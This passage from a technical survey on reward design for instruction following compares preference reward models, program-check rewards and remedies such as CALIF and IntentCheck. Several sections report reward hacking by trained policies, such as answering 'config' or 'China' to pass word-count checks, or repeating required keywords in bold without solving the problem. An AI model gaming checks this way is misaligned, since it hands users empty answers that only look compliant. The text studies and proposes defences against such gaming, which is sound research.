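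A single score would have hidden this tradeoff, showing either the gain in constraint satisfaction or the decline in quality. The checkpoints in each pair share the same pretraining and preference data, so differences in those can't explain the change. The DPO checkpoints still had room to improve on constraints, which fits the earlier argument that ordinary preference pairs teach constraints only weakly. It doesn't prove that argument, because comparing the checkpoints doesn't show how the DPO data treated constraints.

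The OLMo 3 comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint checks, because the final stage of training also included tasks unrelated to constraints, and these could have changed how the models write. To isolate that effect, researchers have to train the same model more than once and vary only the reward, as Yoon and colleagues later did with smaller models.

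## Policies trained or selected with preference reward models

If a reward model penalizes violations, using it to pick the best of several responses or to train the policy should produce answers that follow user constraints more often. Selection is simpler to study because the policy stays fixed.

### Choosing among sixteen responses

Malik and colleagues tested how well REWARDBENCH 2 predicts a reward model's performance in best-of-16 selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests. The tests covered mathematics, coding, reasoning, knowledge, chat and constraint following (IFEval). Each of 113 reward models then picked the response it scored highest for each prompt.

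Across the 113 reward models, the average score on REWARDBENCH 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average result on the seven tests, so a reward model that does well on the benchmark usually picks better responses overall. The correlation was weaker for IFEval, which was also less closely related to the other six tests. A developer who chooses a reward model for the bread assistant by its overall score can therefore be less sure that it will pick answers under 80 words than that it will pick correct ones.

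The correlation also does not show how much selection helps, since the reward models could rank in the same order even if the best of them gained only a point. Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones gave correct responses so often that choosing among 16 responses made little difference. In *IF-RewardBench*'s best-of-8 experiment, which used a mix of models, the best reward model gained only about two percentage points over the probable result of choosing at random.

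### PPO with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues also trained the same starting policy with PPO, using 17 of the reward models in turn. They tried several settings for each and reported the best checkpoint's average score over nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on one of the preference datasets used to train the reward models averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | REWARDBENCH 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
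|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models, training data included Tulu's preferences | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork's preferences | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

In the first row, the reward models' benchmark scores differ by 19 points, but the trained policies all end up within 1.2 points of one another. The benchmark identifies very bad reward models but is little help in predicting which of the decent ones will train the better policy.

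The reward models in the third row score highest on both the benchmark and best-of-16 selection, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in lineage: the reward models came from Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy from Tulu. Both descend from the same Llama base model, so even a difference in later training seems to be enough to cause the problem. The gap remained when the team reduced the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325, which gave the policy more freedom to change. Performance also dropped, but by less, when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts.

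The averages are too coarse to show how well the policies follow constraints. A ten-point change on one task moves a nine-task average by only 1.1 points, so the policies in the first row could differ considerably in how often they obey a word limit.

### RewardAgent

RewardAgent, from Peng and colleagues, adds the results of separate checks to the preference score:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

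Here r_RM is the score from an ordinary reward model, ArmoRM in the experiments. A_x is the set of checks selected for the prompt, a_i is the result of check i, and λ and w_i are weights, all set to 1. One check, for factual accuracy, finds the claims on which two responses disagree, gathers evidence from a search engine or a language model's own knowledge, and scores each response. The other, the constraint check described earlier, averages the results of generated code.

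Replacing the constraint check with a single overall score lowers accuracy on Peng et al.'s pair test from 75.5% to 60.4%. That is slightly below the 62.8% that ArmoRM reaches alone, so adding a second overall score did not help. Replacing the factuality check in the same way lowers accuracy only to 73.6%.

With equal weights, the effect of a violation depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary. The long bread answer meets three of its four constraints, so the code returns 0.75 for it and 1 for the short answer. The short answer therefore ranks higher unless the preference score favors the long answer by 0.25 or more. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open model, one of the newer Skywork reward models scored chosen responses above rejected ones by an average of 4.2 to 6.7 points, depending on which of three preference datasets was used. With that model in the formula,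 one broken constraint would rarely change the ranking unless the developer gave the check more weight.

Peng and colleagues then used RewardAgent to pick the best of 32 responses per prompt from Llama3-8B Instruct and from GPT-4o. For both policies, its picks scored higher on IFEval than ArmoRM's. The Llama results improved further when the constraint check ran on every prompt, instead of only when a language model judged it necessary.

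They also compared the two scorers in DPO training. The policy was a version of Zephyr-7B trained only on example answers. They built one set of preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses from various models to each instruction. For the other set, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions. In both sets, the highest-scored response became the chosen one and the lowest-scored the rejected one. CELLO, in the last column, is another test of how well models follow complex instructions.

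| Responses in the pairs | Source of the labels | IFEval | CELLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, the original labels | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| UltraFeedback | ArmoRM | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardAgent | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| The policy's own | ArmoRM | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| The policy's own | RewardAgent | 58.2 | 65.7 |

ArmoRM alone raised IFEval scores by 15 points with one set of responses and 9 with the other, so preference training can make a weak policy follow instructions better. The added checks made little difference on UltraFeedback but gained 5.5 points on the policy's own responses, probably because UltraFeedback mixes responses from strong and weak models. Its better-written responses also tend to follow instructions better, so a reward model can pick them without checking any constraint. Responses from a single policy are closer in quality, so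 the labels favor those that follow instructions only if the scorer detects violations.

### Stronger policies before and after training

Zephyr started with an IFEval score of 43%, which left plenty of room for improvement. Four other projects trained policies almost entirely with a preference reward model, and most of those policies started with higher scores.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) sampled two responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of a large set of real user requests, labeled the pairs with a reward model, and ran DPO on the 40% with the largest score gaps. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, then used it for GRPO. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) used GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward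 model and 7,500 prompts. The last stage of *Rufus-Air* also used GRPO, with a newer Skywork model and a deduction for excessive length.

| Starting policy | Reward model | Constraint test | Chat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | IFEval 77.3 → 76.0 | AlpacaEval 33.5 → 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ArmoRM | IFEval 77.3 → 76.0 | AlpacaEval 33.5 → 37.6 |
| Nemotron 8B, reasoning only | 72B, own training | IFEval 66.3 → 45.5 | Arena-Hard 71.7 → 89.9 |
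| Nemotron 8B, with and without reasoning | 72B, own training | IFEval 70.8 → 50.1 | Arena-Hard 70.0 → 90.1 |
| Nemotron 14B, reasoning only | 72B, own training | IFEval 69.8 → 56.2 | Arena-Hard 76.9 → 93.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned to reason | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | IFBench 24.8 → 22.1 | WildBench 14.3 → 50.4 |
| Rufus-Air before its last stage | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | IFBench 80.0 → 80.7 | Arena-Hard v2 83.1 → 89.1 |

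The IFEval figures for Qwen are averages of four scoring methods, while those for Nemotron are based on the prompts where every constraint was met under strict scoring. Chat results improved in every row, but compliance with constraints stayed about level or fell.

The losses in *Nemotron-Cascade* are by far the largest. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model lost 21 points, equivalent to more than 110 of IFEval's 541 prompts. Its reward model had scored 95% on the first RewardBench, so the losses could not have been predicted from its general accuracy. The developers offer two explanations: the training prompts resembled IFEval's, so training changed how the policy answered such requests, and the reward model favored qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict constraints.

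IFBench scores for the same three models rose by one to three points, from starting scores between 21% and 24%. If the models had become worse at following instructions in general, scores on both benchmarks should have fallen. Answers became shorter during training, which may have caused some to miss IFEval's minimum lengths, such as "at least 400 words". The published scores don't separate types of constraint, so this explanation is a guess.

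The Qwen results are milder, and the researchers caution that small differences on IFEval are probably noise. But in the Skywork run, the share of prompts passed under strict scoring fell from 72.5% to 68.0%, while the share passed under loose scoring rose from 75.0% to 75.8%. Loose scoring ignores bold marks and an opening or closing line, so the trained policy had probably begun adding these to answers that otherwise followed the rules.

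The same policies improved on InFoBench, where a language model judges broader requirements. Scores rose from 78.1% to 82.0% with the Skywork reward model and to 83.5% with ArmoRM. On FollowBench, which also tests instructions with several constraints, the policy trained with Skywork improved from 60.0% to 62.7% on format constraints but fell from 60.0% to 52.8% on constraints that narrow an answer's content. Preference training can evidently make the same policy better at meeting one kind of requirement and worse at meeting another.

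Bhaskar and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, with 12 starting points from Llama and Qwen models, half of them prompted or trained to reason first. IFBench scores rose in five cases and fell in seven, never by more than 2.7 points. IFBench has 300 prompts, so changes of that size could easily be due to chance. In the same runs, the average score on three chat tests rose by 15 to 50 points. After training, the Llama models' reasoning included lists of the prompt's constraints and repeated revisions of drafts, but IFBench scores did not reliably improve.

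*Rufus-Air* kept its IFBench score at 80% partly by leaving prompts meant to teach instruction-following out of the preference stage, because the reward model "could not reliably assess complex constraint satisfaction". Earlier stages had already trained the policy on checked constraints. In a trial with prompts from HelpSteer3, a dataset with more varied and complex instructions, the reward rose slowly while instruction-following got worse. *Rufus-Air* also put the preference stage last, to limit how long the policy could exploit the reward model's errors.

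The order of training may matter as well. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) puts constraint training before preference training and reports that the preference stage has a negligible effect on instruction-following scores. That stage uses a generative reward model, while the first version used a scalar one. Because both the order and the reward model changed, either could explain the improvement.

### Why obedience may not improve

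Training might leave obedience unchanged for three main reasons. The reward may not penalize violations, the policy may never produce a compliant response to reward, or regularization, such as the KL penalty, may keep the policy too close to its starting point.

A lack of compliant responses is an obstacle on hard prompts. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, found that most language models get the same easy prompts right and the same hard ones wrong. This makes it difficult to build pairs in which only one response complies. When every response in a GRPO group violates the constraint, the reward model's scores still produce advantages, but these reflect only style, detail and the degree of the violation. Bhaskar and colleagues' policies scored between 16% and 25% on IFBench before training, so such prompts may partly explain their flat results.

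That explanation fails for RewardAgent's best-of-32 experiment. Both scorers chose from the same 32 responses, and RewardAgent's picks were more compliant, so ArmoRM must have passed over compliant responses. Regularization cannot be the cause either, because selection leaves the policy unchanged. The best-of-8 results from *IF-RewardBench* support the same conclusion, since language-model judges picked responses that met more constraints than those the reward models picked.

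The Qwen experiment extends this test to training. The researchers kept the policy, prompts, sampled responses and algorithm the same but labeled the responses with checklists instead of a reward model, and DPO raised the IFEval average to 78.6%. Each scorer kept its own 40% of the pairs, so the two training sets were not identical, but the policy's responses contained useful information about constraints that the reward models' labels did not convey.

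*Nemotron-Cascade* gives the best evidence on regularization because its developers removed the KL penalty. Without it, the policies changed, yet they followed IFEval's instructions less often. They had passed about two-thirds of its prompts before training, so they could already produce compliant answers to many such requests. The large gains on chat tests in Bhaskar and colleagues' runs also show that those policies changed a lot, though a policy's style can change considerably without the policy getting any better at counting words. Malik and colleagues' runs with a lower KL coefficient are inconclusive because they used only the mismatched reward models and the results were averaged over all tasks.

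The reward is therefore the most likely cause of the lower IFEval scores, and it could lower them in two ways. If the reward is higher for bold type regardless of the constraints, the policy will use more bold type everywhere, including where a user has forbidden it. If the reward is lower for responses that follow constraints because they are shorter or plainer, training will directly discourage the policy from following constraints. Scoring the starting policy's responses with and without the constraint in the prompt would distinguish the two.

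A fourth possibility is that the training prompts contain few constraints. This probably explains why IFBench scores barely changed in the last stage of *Rufus-Air*, and it is not evidence against the reward model. A cleaner experiment would use only prompts with constraints that the starting policy sometimes follows and sometimes violates. Researchers would train one copy of the policy with the reward model and another with a program that checks the constraints, each at several strengths of the KL penalty. If only the copy trained with the checker followed constraints more often, the reward model would be at fault. None of these studies combines all of those controls.

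## Policies trained on program checks

Developers can leave out the preference reward model and train a policy directly on the results of program checks. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin and colleagues call this IF-RLVR, for instruction following by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Any violation that the checks can detect lowers the reward. Policies trained this way follow constraints much more often, but many write worse answers because the checks don't test whether a response answers the request.

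### How the training works

Pyatkin and colleagues built each training prompt by taking an ordinary request from a public fine-tuning dataset and adding up to six constraints. They used IFEval's constraint types and IFTrain, a set of 29 new types they wrote for training. One of the new types requires a given word to appear an exact number of times, and another forbids full stops. They used a list of conflicting types to keep contradictory constraints out of the same prompt. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

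The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and code checks each response against every constraint. Write v_i for the result of check i, either 1 or 0. With n constraints of equal weight, the reward is the average result:

$$r_{\mathrm{ver}} = \frac{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_n}{n}$$

GRPO then compares the responses to the same prompt. Suppose four responses about bread dough meet three, two, two and one of their four constraints. Their rewards are 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the best response more likely and the worst less likely, even though none meets all four constraints.

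Some developers reward only full compliance, in which case these four answers would provide no signal. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent open model that received partial credit during training but was scored only on full compliance in evaluation.

Averaging has its own weakness, since the average can be high even when the policy never meets one of the constraints. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small programming task. The policy had to build a program that labels multiples of 3, multiples of 11 and multiples of both, and 60 tests checked the program on the numbers from 1 to 60. With the average as its reward, the policy at one point in training produced programs that passed 98% of the tests but had only a 0.03% chance of correctly labeling 33, the only number in that range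 divisible by both.

Yamashita and colleagues' own method ranks responses by Pareto dominance, as *IF-RewardBench* does, instead of by an average. At the same point in training, its programs judged 33 constraints correctly more than 99% of the time. The team also reports higher rates of full compliance on instruction-following tasks.

### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar constraints

IFBench shares no constraint types with the training data, so it tests whether a policy can follow kinds of constraints it wasn't trained on. Pyatkin and colleagues found large gains on both IFEval and IFBench. The base models in the table have no scores from before training because they could not yet chat.

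| Starting model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base, trained to reason first | 87.8 after training | 53.7 after training |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base, trained to reason first | 88.2 after training | 54.1 after training |

These results support the earlier suspicion about preference rewards. Bhaskar and colleagues' policies started between 16% and 25% on IFBench and stayed in that range after training with a preference reward model. The Tülu and OLMo policies started at about the same level and gained 19 and 28 points when trained with program checks, so a low starting score does not prevent learning. However, the Tülu and OLMo training prompts all contained constraints, which may account for part of the difference.

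In experiments on generalization, policies trained with up to five or six constraints per prompt did better than those trained with up to three, even though IFEval prompts never have more than three and IFBench prompts never more than two. A policy trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than one trained and tested on the same range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better. A developer who cares about an 80-word limit should therefore also train on much shorter and much longer limits.

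Policies generalized unevenly between constraint types. Removing all length constraints or all keyword constraints from training lowered IFEval scores the most, while removing letter-case or format constraints made little difference. In the full Tülu run, accuracy on IFBench's word-level constraints, such as using only words whose length is a prime number, rose from 7% to 48%. Accuracy on its counting constraints rose only from 45% to 53%.

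The same checks are less useful for building preference pairs. Pyatkin and colleagues collected responses from five other models and paired a fully compliant response with a noncompliant one for each of 31,751 prompts. Training the same Tülu checkpoint with DPO on these pairs lowered its IFEval score slightly, to 79.7%, while training it with GRPO on the same prompts raised it to 89.7%. The gap on IFBench was only 1.3 points.

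*IFDECORATOR* found much the same with the policy's own responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each of 3,625 difficult prompts, but only 20% of the prompts had both a success and a failure. After DPO on those pairs, the model scored 71.5% on IFEval, about a point lower than before. DPO had worked well for word limits, where developers can choose a limit that an existing response already meets, but with several fixed constraints they first have to find a response that meets them all.

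### Quality and the reward-model bonus

The Tülu policy's gains came with a drop in its score on the AlpacaEval chat test, from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning changed by less than 2.5 points. A GPT-4.1 judge that saw the requests without their constraints also preferred the responses the policy wrote before training.

One request was a math problem about the best discount for a flower shop. The constraints were a minimum of 972 words, several required keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The trained policy kept repeating the required words in bold and never solved the problem. Pyatkin and colleagues treat this as reward hacking.

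*Instella-MoE Technical Report* says replacing a learned reward model with code "avoids reward hacking on long reasoning traces". This may remove the incentive to write persuasive but empty reasoning, but it doesn't stop the policy from writing an empty final answer.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to protect quality by adding a preference reward model. If V is the reward from the checks and S the reward model's score, the final reward is

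$$F = \begin{cases} V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. In this design, code still checks the constraints, and the reward model scores only the response's overall quality, which it does better than detecting violations.

The resulting policy scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, recovering most of the loss. It scored 86.1% on IFEval, keeping a little under half of the gain, and 30% on IFBench, keeping about a quarter. The size of the bonus may be one reason it didn't keep more. If V ranged from 0 to 1, a good answer that met one constraint in four would earn 1.25, while a poor answer that met all four would earn 0.5, so quality would outweigh obedience. A smaller bonus might keep more of the gain, but the study tested only this one. The run also stopped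 after 1,100 steps, and longer training might have raised obedience further.

### Matched runs on five models

Yoon and colleagues measured the loss of quality more systematically. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and the Tülu 3 8B DPO model. They trained all five on the same 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints, and used the average check result as the reward. They then evaluated the policies on IFBench the same way they had evaluated the leading models, except that GPT-5.6 Sol alone rated quality, on a scale from 1 to 10.

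Averaged over the five configurations, IF-RLVR raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 44.93% and lowered response quality from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in every configuration. It fell most on word-level constraints, where constraint satisfaction also improved the most and responses became much shorter.

Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the policy went from failing the checks to passing them. Some loss is expected there, because obeying a constraint can make an answer worse even without any hacking. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the policy had already passed the checks before training. On those prompts, the policy could already obey the constraints and write a better answer.

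One of these prompts asked what a piece of code does and said that no word could appear more than five times. The untrained policy explained the code in three sentences, passed the check and received 7 out of 10. After IF-RLVR, the policy answered only "config", which also passed the check but received 1 out of 10.

### What the checker leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. Under an ideal model that takes both request and constraints into account, the probability of a response is proportional to a product of two factors:

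$$p(y\mid x)\times p(c\mid x,y)$$

Bayes' rule also divides this product by p(c | x), which is the same for every response and so doesn't affect which response is best. Program checks estimate p(c | x, y), the probability that the response meets the constraints. The reward in IF-RLVR omits p(y | x), the probability of the response given the request alone. "Config" and the three-sentence explanation both satisfy the constraint, so the checks can't distinguish them, but a model asked to explain the code would be far more likely to write the explanation.

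The omitted factor can be estimated with the reference policy, the frozen copy of the model from before training. Yoon and colleagues remove the constraints from the prompt and average the log-probability of the response's tokens:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For example, one prompt was to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. The untrained policy's explanation had an average log-probability of −1.25 per token, or a typical probability of 29%. The IF-RLVR policy wrote one vague sentence about speed and then "Every sentence ends with an emoji." Its response averaged −5.05, or 0.6% per token.

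Adding this likelihood to the reward does not prevent the loss of quality. Yoon and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B a bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ) for any response with a positive check result. The average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, slightly lower than under plain IF-RLVR. The average response also grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, another repetition is easy to predict, so repeating it raises the average likelihood without adding anything to the answer.

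### CALIF

Yoon and colleagues' working remedy, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), rewards a response for having an ordinary likelihood instead of the highest possible one. Before training, the reference policy writes two responses for each prompt, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. Both are then scored against the request alone. The constrained response gives the lower bound ℓ₀, and the unconstrained one gives the upper bound ℓ₁. If ℓ₀ is no higher than ℓ₁, the reward is

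$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\mathrm{ver}} & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0\\ r_{\mathrm{ver}} + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r_{\mathrm{ver}}>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

A response inside the range that fails every check gets nothing. If the bounds are reversed, no response gets a bonus, and responses above ℓ₁ still get zero. The main experiments set α to 0.1.

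Suppose a user asks why bread dough rests and wants the answer in at most 80 words and three bullet points. Let ℓ₀ be −1.5 and ℓ₁ be −0.9.

| Response | Checks passed | Log-likelihood ℓ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer, 75 words, three bullets | 2 of 2 | −1.2 | 1.1 |
| Three bullets of one word each | 2 of 2 | −5.0 | 1.0 |
| Clear answer, 130 words, three bullets | 1 of 2 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
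| Three bullets repeating one phrase | 2 of 2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The clear 75-word answer scores highest, but the one-word bullets score almost as high. Their reward is above the group average, so GRPO would still make them more likely. The bonus has more effect once most responses pass the checks. If two responses earn 1.1 and two earn 1.0, GRPO divides by the small standard deviation and gives the first two an advantage of +1 and the other two −1. This may explain why CALIF preserved quality at every α that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

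Across the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64% and left quality at 4.59, just above its starting value. Quality did not change where the policy had already passed the checks, but fell by 0.28 points where it went from failing to passing, compared with 2.05 under IF-RLVR. GPT-5.6 Sol compared the two trained policies' answers and preferred CALIF's in 1,065 of 1,500 cases and IF-RLVR's in 222.

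Both bounds are necessary. On Qwen3-1.7B, removing the lower bound gave 43.0% constraint satisfaction and a quality of 2.16, almost the same as IF-RLVR. Removing the upper bound led to longer responses and a quality of 3.51. The full method scored 28.8% on constraint satisfaction and 4.01 on quality, compared with 22.2% and 3.98 before training.

CALIF depends on the reference policy answering the request well, since it has no other standard for a good answer. It may also work less well for constraints that change the whole text. For example, if a user writes in English and the system prompt requires French, a French answer is less likely given the request alone. If the constrained reference response is also in French, ℓ₀ falls too and the range adjusts. If the reference policy answered in English despite the rule, a good French answer may miss the bonus, although it still earns the reward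 for passing the check.

### Whether a KL penalty or a judge would do

Strengthening the KL penalty, which also keeps the policy close to the reference policy, is not a substitute for CALIF. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with IF-RLVR at seven strengths of the penalty. At the strongest, β = 0.05, quality returned to 3.98, but constraint satisfaction was only 23.0%, less than one percentage point above its level before training. The penalty applies to every departure from the reference policy, including the changes needed to satisfy the constraints. The reference policy is also given the constraints when the penalty is calculated, so the penalty does not measure how well the response fits the request without them.

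Other studies report similar results. In *IFDECORATOR*, policies trained with a KL penalty but no check on the content still often exploited the programs. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a policy first on mathematics and then on constraints. Weak KL penalties only delayed the loss of mathematical ability. The strongest penalty prevented most of the loss but also produced the smallest gain in obedience to the constraints.

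A language-model judge is a more direct way to reward quality. Yoon and colleagues replaced the likelihood bonus with a bonus of the same size for responses that a judge scored above its average. The judge was either the untrained policy or Qwen3-30B-A3B, a stronger model.

| Bonus from | Tülu 3 8B: constraints met | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: constraints met | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: quality |
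|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 | 43.3% | 4.95 |
| The policy as its own judge | 28.1% | 4.64 | 39.3% | 5.23 |
| The stronger judge | 26.9% | 5.43 | 41.0% | 5.32 |

Training with the stronger judge produced better answers that followed the constraints slightly less well. The gain in quality may be partly an artifact, because the training judge and the final evaluation used the same prompt. CALIF takes less compute, since it needs no extra model and at most one additional pass of the reference policy over each response. On these figures, neither approach is clearly better, and a developer with a good judge could reasonably choose either.

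### Rewarding the content as well

Goldstein and colleagues include the answer's content in the reward. Their training set, LIFT-Train, has the same kinds of task as LIFT-Bench and uses the benchmark's score as the reward, so a policy also has to cover the required points. In the versions with an outline, following the outline counts for 10% of the reward. A response that obeys every format rule but contains no real document earns very little.

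Qwen2.5-7B was trained separately on LIFT-Train and IFTrain. In the IFTrain run, a response earned a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. The table shows scores after 180 training steps.

| Test | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| LIFT-Bench | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
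| ComplexBench | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

The policy trained on IFTrain learned to give short answers, which pass many checks. Its median response length on held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. At step 180, more than a quarter of its responses had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8. The policy received full marks for answering "China" to a prompt that asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the 1911 revolution in China, with no word used more than four times.

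Training on LIFT-Train produced no such responses, and the median length stayed between 389 and 534 words. The policy learned the constraints in its training data very well, but it improved by less than one point on IFBench, where the constraints were unfamiliar. IFTrain's constraints resemble IFBench's much more closely than LIFT-Train's do.

The datasets differ in several ways, so it is hard to credit the content reward alone for preventing collapse. LIFT-Train prompts call for whole documents, which are long from the start, while many IFTrain prompts allow a short reply. LIFT-Train also gives partial credit and uses different constraints. As a control, Goldstein and colleagues trained on a version of LIFT-Train without outlines, in which every constraint covered the whole response, as in IFTrain. Responses did not collapse in that run either, which rules out the outlines as the explanation,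 but the topics and the partial credit still differed from IFTrain. Adding required content to IFTrain prompts would be a better test.

The small changes on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are also weaker evidence than the collapse in length. The 1.8-point loss on AdvancedIF could depend on the model, as the effect of IF-RLVR did in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. On that benchmark's complex single-turn requests, IF-RLVR lowered the share of responses meeting every criterion from 18.1% to 12.4% for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, but raised it from 41.1% to 44.6% for Qwen3-4B with reasoning.

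The habit of answering briefly can spread to other tasks. Wei and colleagues trained two models on IFTrain and tested them on competition mathematics. As training went on, fewer responses began with a step-by-step derivation and more began with the answer. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in 4 attempts fell, as did the share it solved at least once in 32. Changing how a response opened also changed the chance of solving the problem, so the opening was at least partly responsible for the decline.

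A later round of mathematics training did not restore the derivations. GRPO learns only from prompts whose samples include both right and wrong solutions, and after 20 steps only 1.6% of prompts met that condition, down from 33.6%. Wei and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the exact figures are uncertain. The Tülu policy's mathematics score barely changed, which suggests that a model with more prior training may be less vulnerable.

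### Checking the intent

*IFDECORATOR* adds a judge called IntentCheck, which identifies what the user wanted apart from the constraints and checks whether the response provides it. The reward is 1 if the response passes IntentCheck, every program check and every item on a checklist for the soft constraints, and 0 otherwise. An answer of "China" that met every constraint would therefore get 0, whereas under CALIF it would only miss the bonus.

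An all-or-nothing reward needs prompts on which the policy sometimes succeeds, so the researchers had a model add constraints to requests until Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct succeeded on at least one but no more than four of its eight attempts. Without this filter for overly hard prompts, the 7-billion-parameter policy's final IFEval score was 4.6 points lower.

Trip wires are test prompts that measure hacking by including an easy shortcut. One is a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets, with "<<title>>" given as the pattern. A policy that copies the pattern instead of writing a title has taken the shortcut. Trip wires are not used in training, so the policy is never rewarded for avoiding them. However, they detect only shortcuts that someone anticipated.

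IntentCheck reduced the share of trip wires the policy triggered from 14.5% to 7.6%. That share peaked at 66% in a run rewarded by program checks alone. Qwen2.5 policies trained with IntentCheck improved on IFEval from 72.6% to 83.7% at 7 billion parameters and from 79.5% to 87.4% at 32 billion, while their average over 12 general tests hardly changed. A policy trained without IntentCheck scored higher on IFEval, at 90.0%.

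Even with the veto, the smaller policy fell from 57.6% to 48.8% on FollowBench's content constraints, though it improved from 60.7% to 73.3% on format constraints. The larger policy improved slightly on both. A judge that checks only whether the response fulfills the user's general intent may accept an answer that ignores a more specific request about its content.

### How much obedience the remedies give up

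Three of the studies report IFBench scores for both a plain program reward and a remedy. The table shows changes in points from the starting policy, and each study measures quality on its own scale.

| Remedy | IFBench, checks alone | IFBench, with remedy | Quality, checks alone | Quality, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model bonus (Pyatkin and colleagues) | +19.1 | +4.5 | −12.2 on AlpacaEval | −1.9 |
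| CALIF (Yoon and colleagues) | +18.0 | +7.7 | −1.55 on a 1–10 scale | +0.08 |
| LIFT-Train (Goldstein and colleagues) | +16.0 | +0.8 | −1.8 on AdvancedIF | +0.9 |

Each remedy loses more than half of the gain in compliance with constraints. CALIF has the best balance of the three, and its comparison is also the cleanest because only the reward differed between its runs. LIFT-Train's result is weak evidence of how much rewarding content reduces compliance, because its training prompts did not include IFBench-style constraints.

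IFBench counts "config" as a success even though it doesn't answer the request, so some of the IFBench gain lost under CALIF did not reflect better responses. A fairer measure would count only responses that obey the constraints and also answer the request. AdvancedIF comes close, since its criteria cover both. When Yoon and colleagues' published figures are averaged over the five configurations, the share of responses that met every criterion was 28.3% before training, 27.6% after IF-RLVR and 31.8% after CALIF. By this measure, plain program rewards did not help on average, even though they had raised the IFBench score by 18 points. CALIF raised the IFBench score by less but improved the AdvancedIF average by 3.5 points.

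The remaining violations matter most where they make an answer useless, as with the printed label. In such cases, the developer can run the same word count on each finished answer and request another if it fails. This easily corrects a policy that writes good answers and sometimes exceeds 80 words, but not one that has learned to reply with one word, because all of its answers will pass.

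## Policies trained on judged checklists and rubrics

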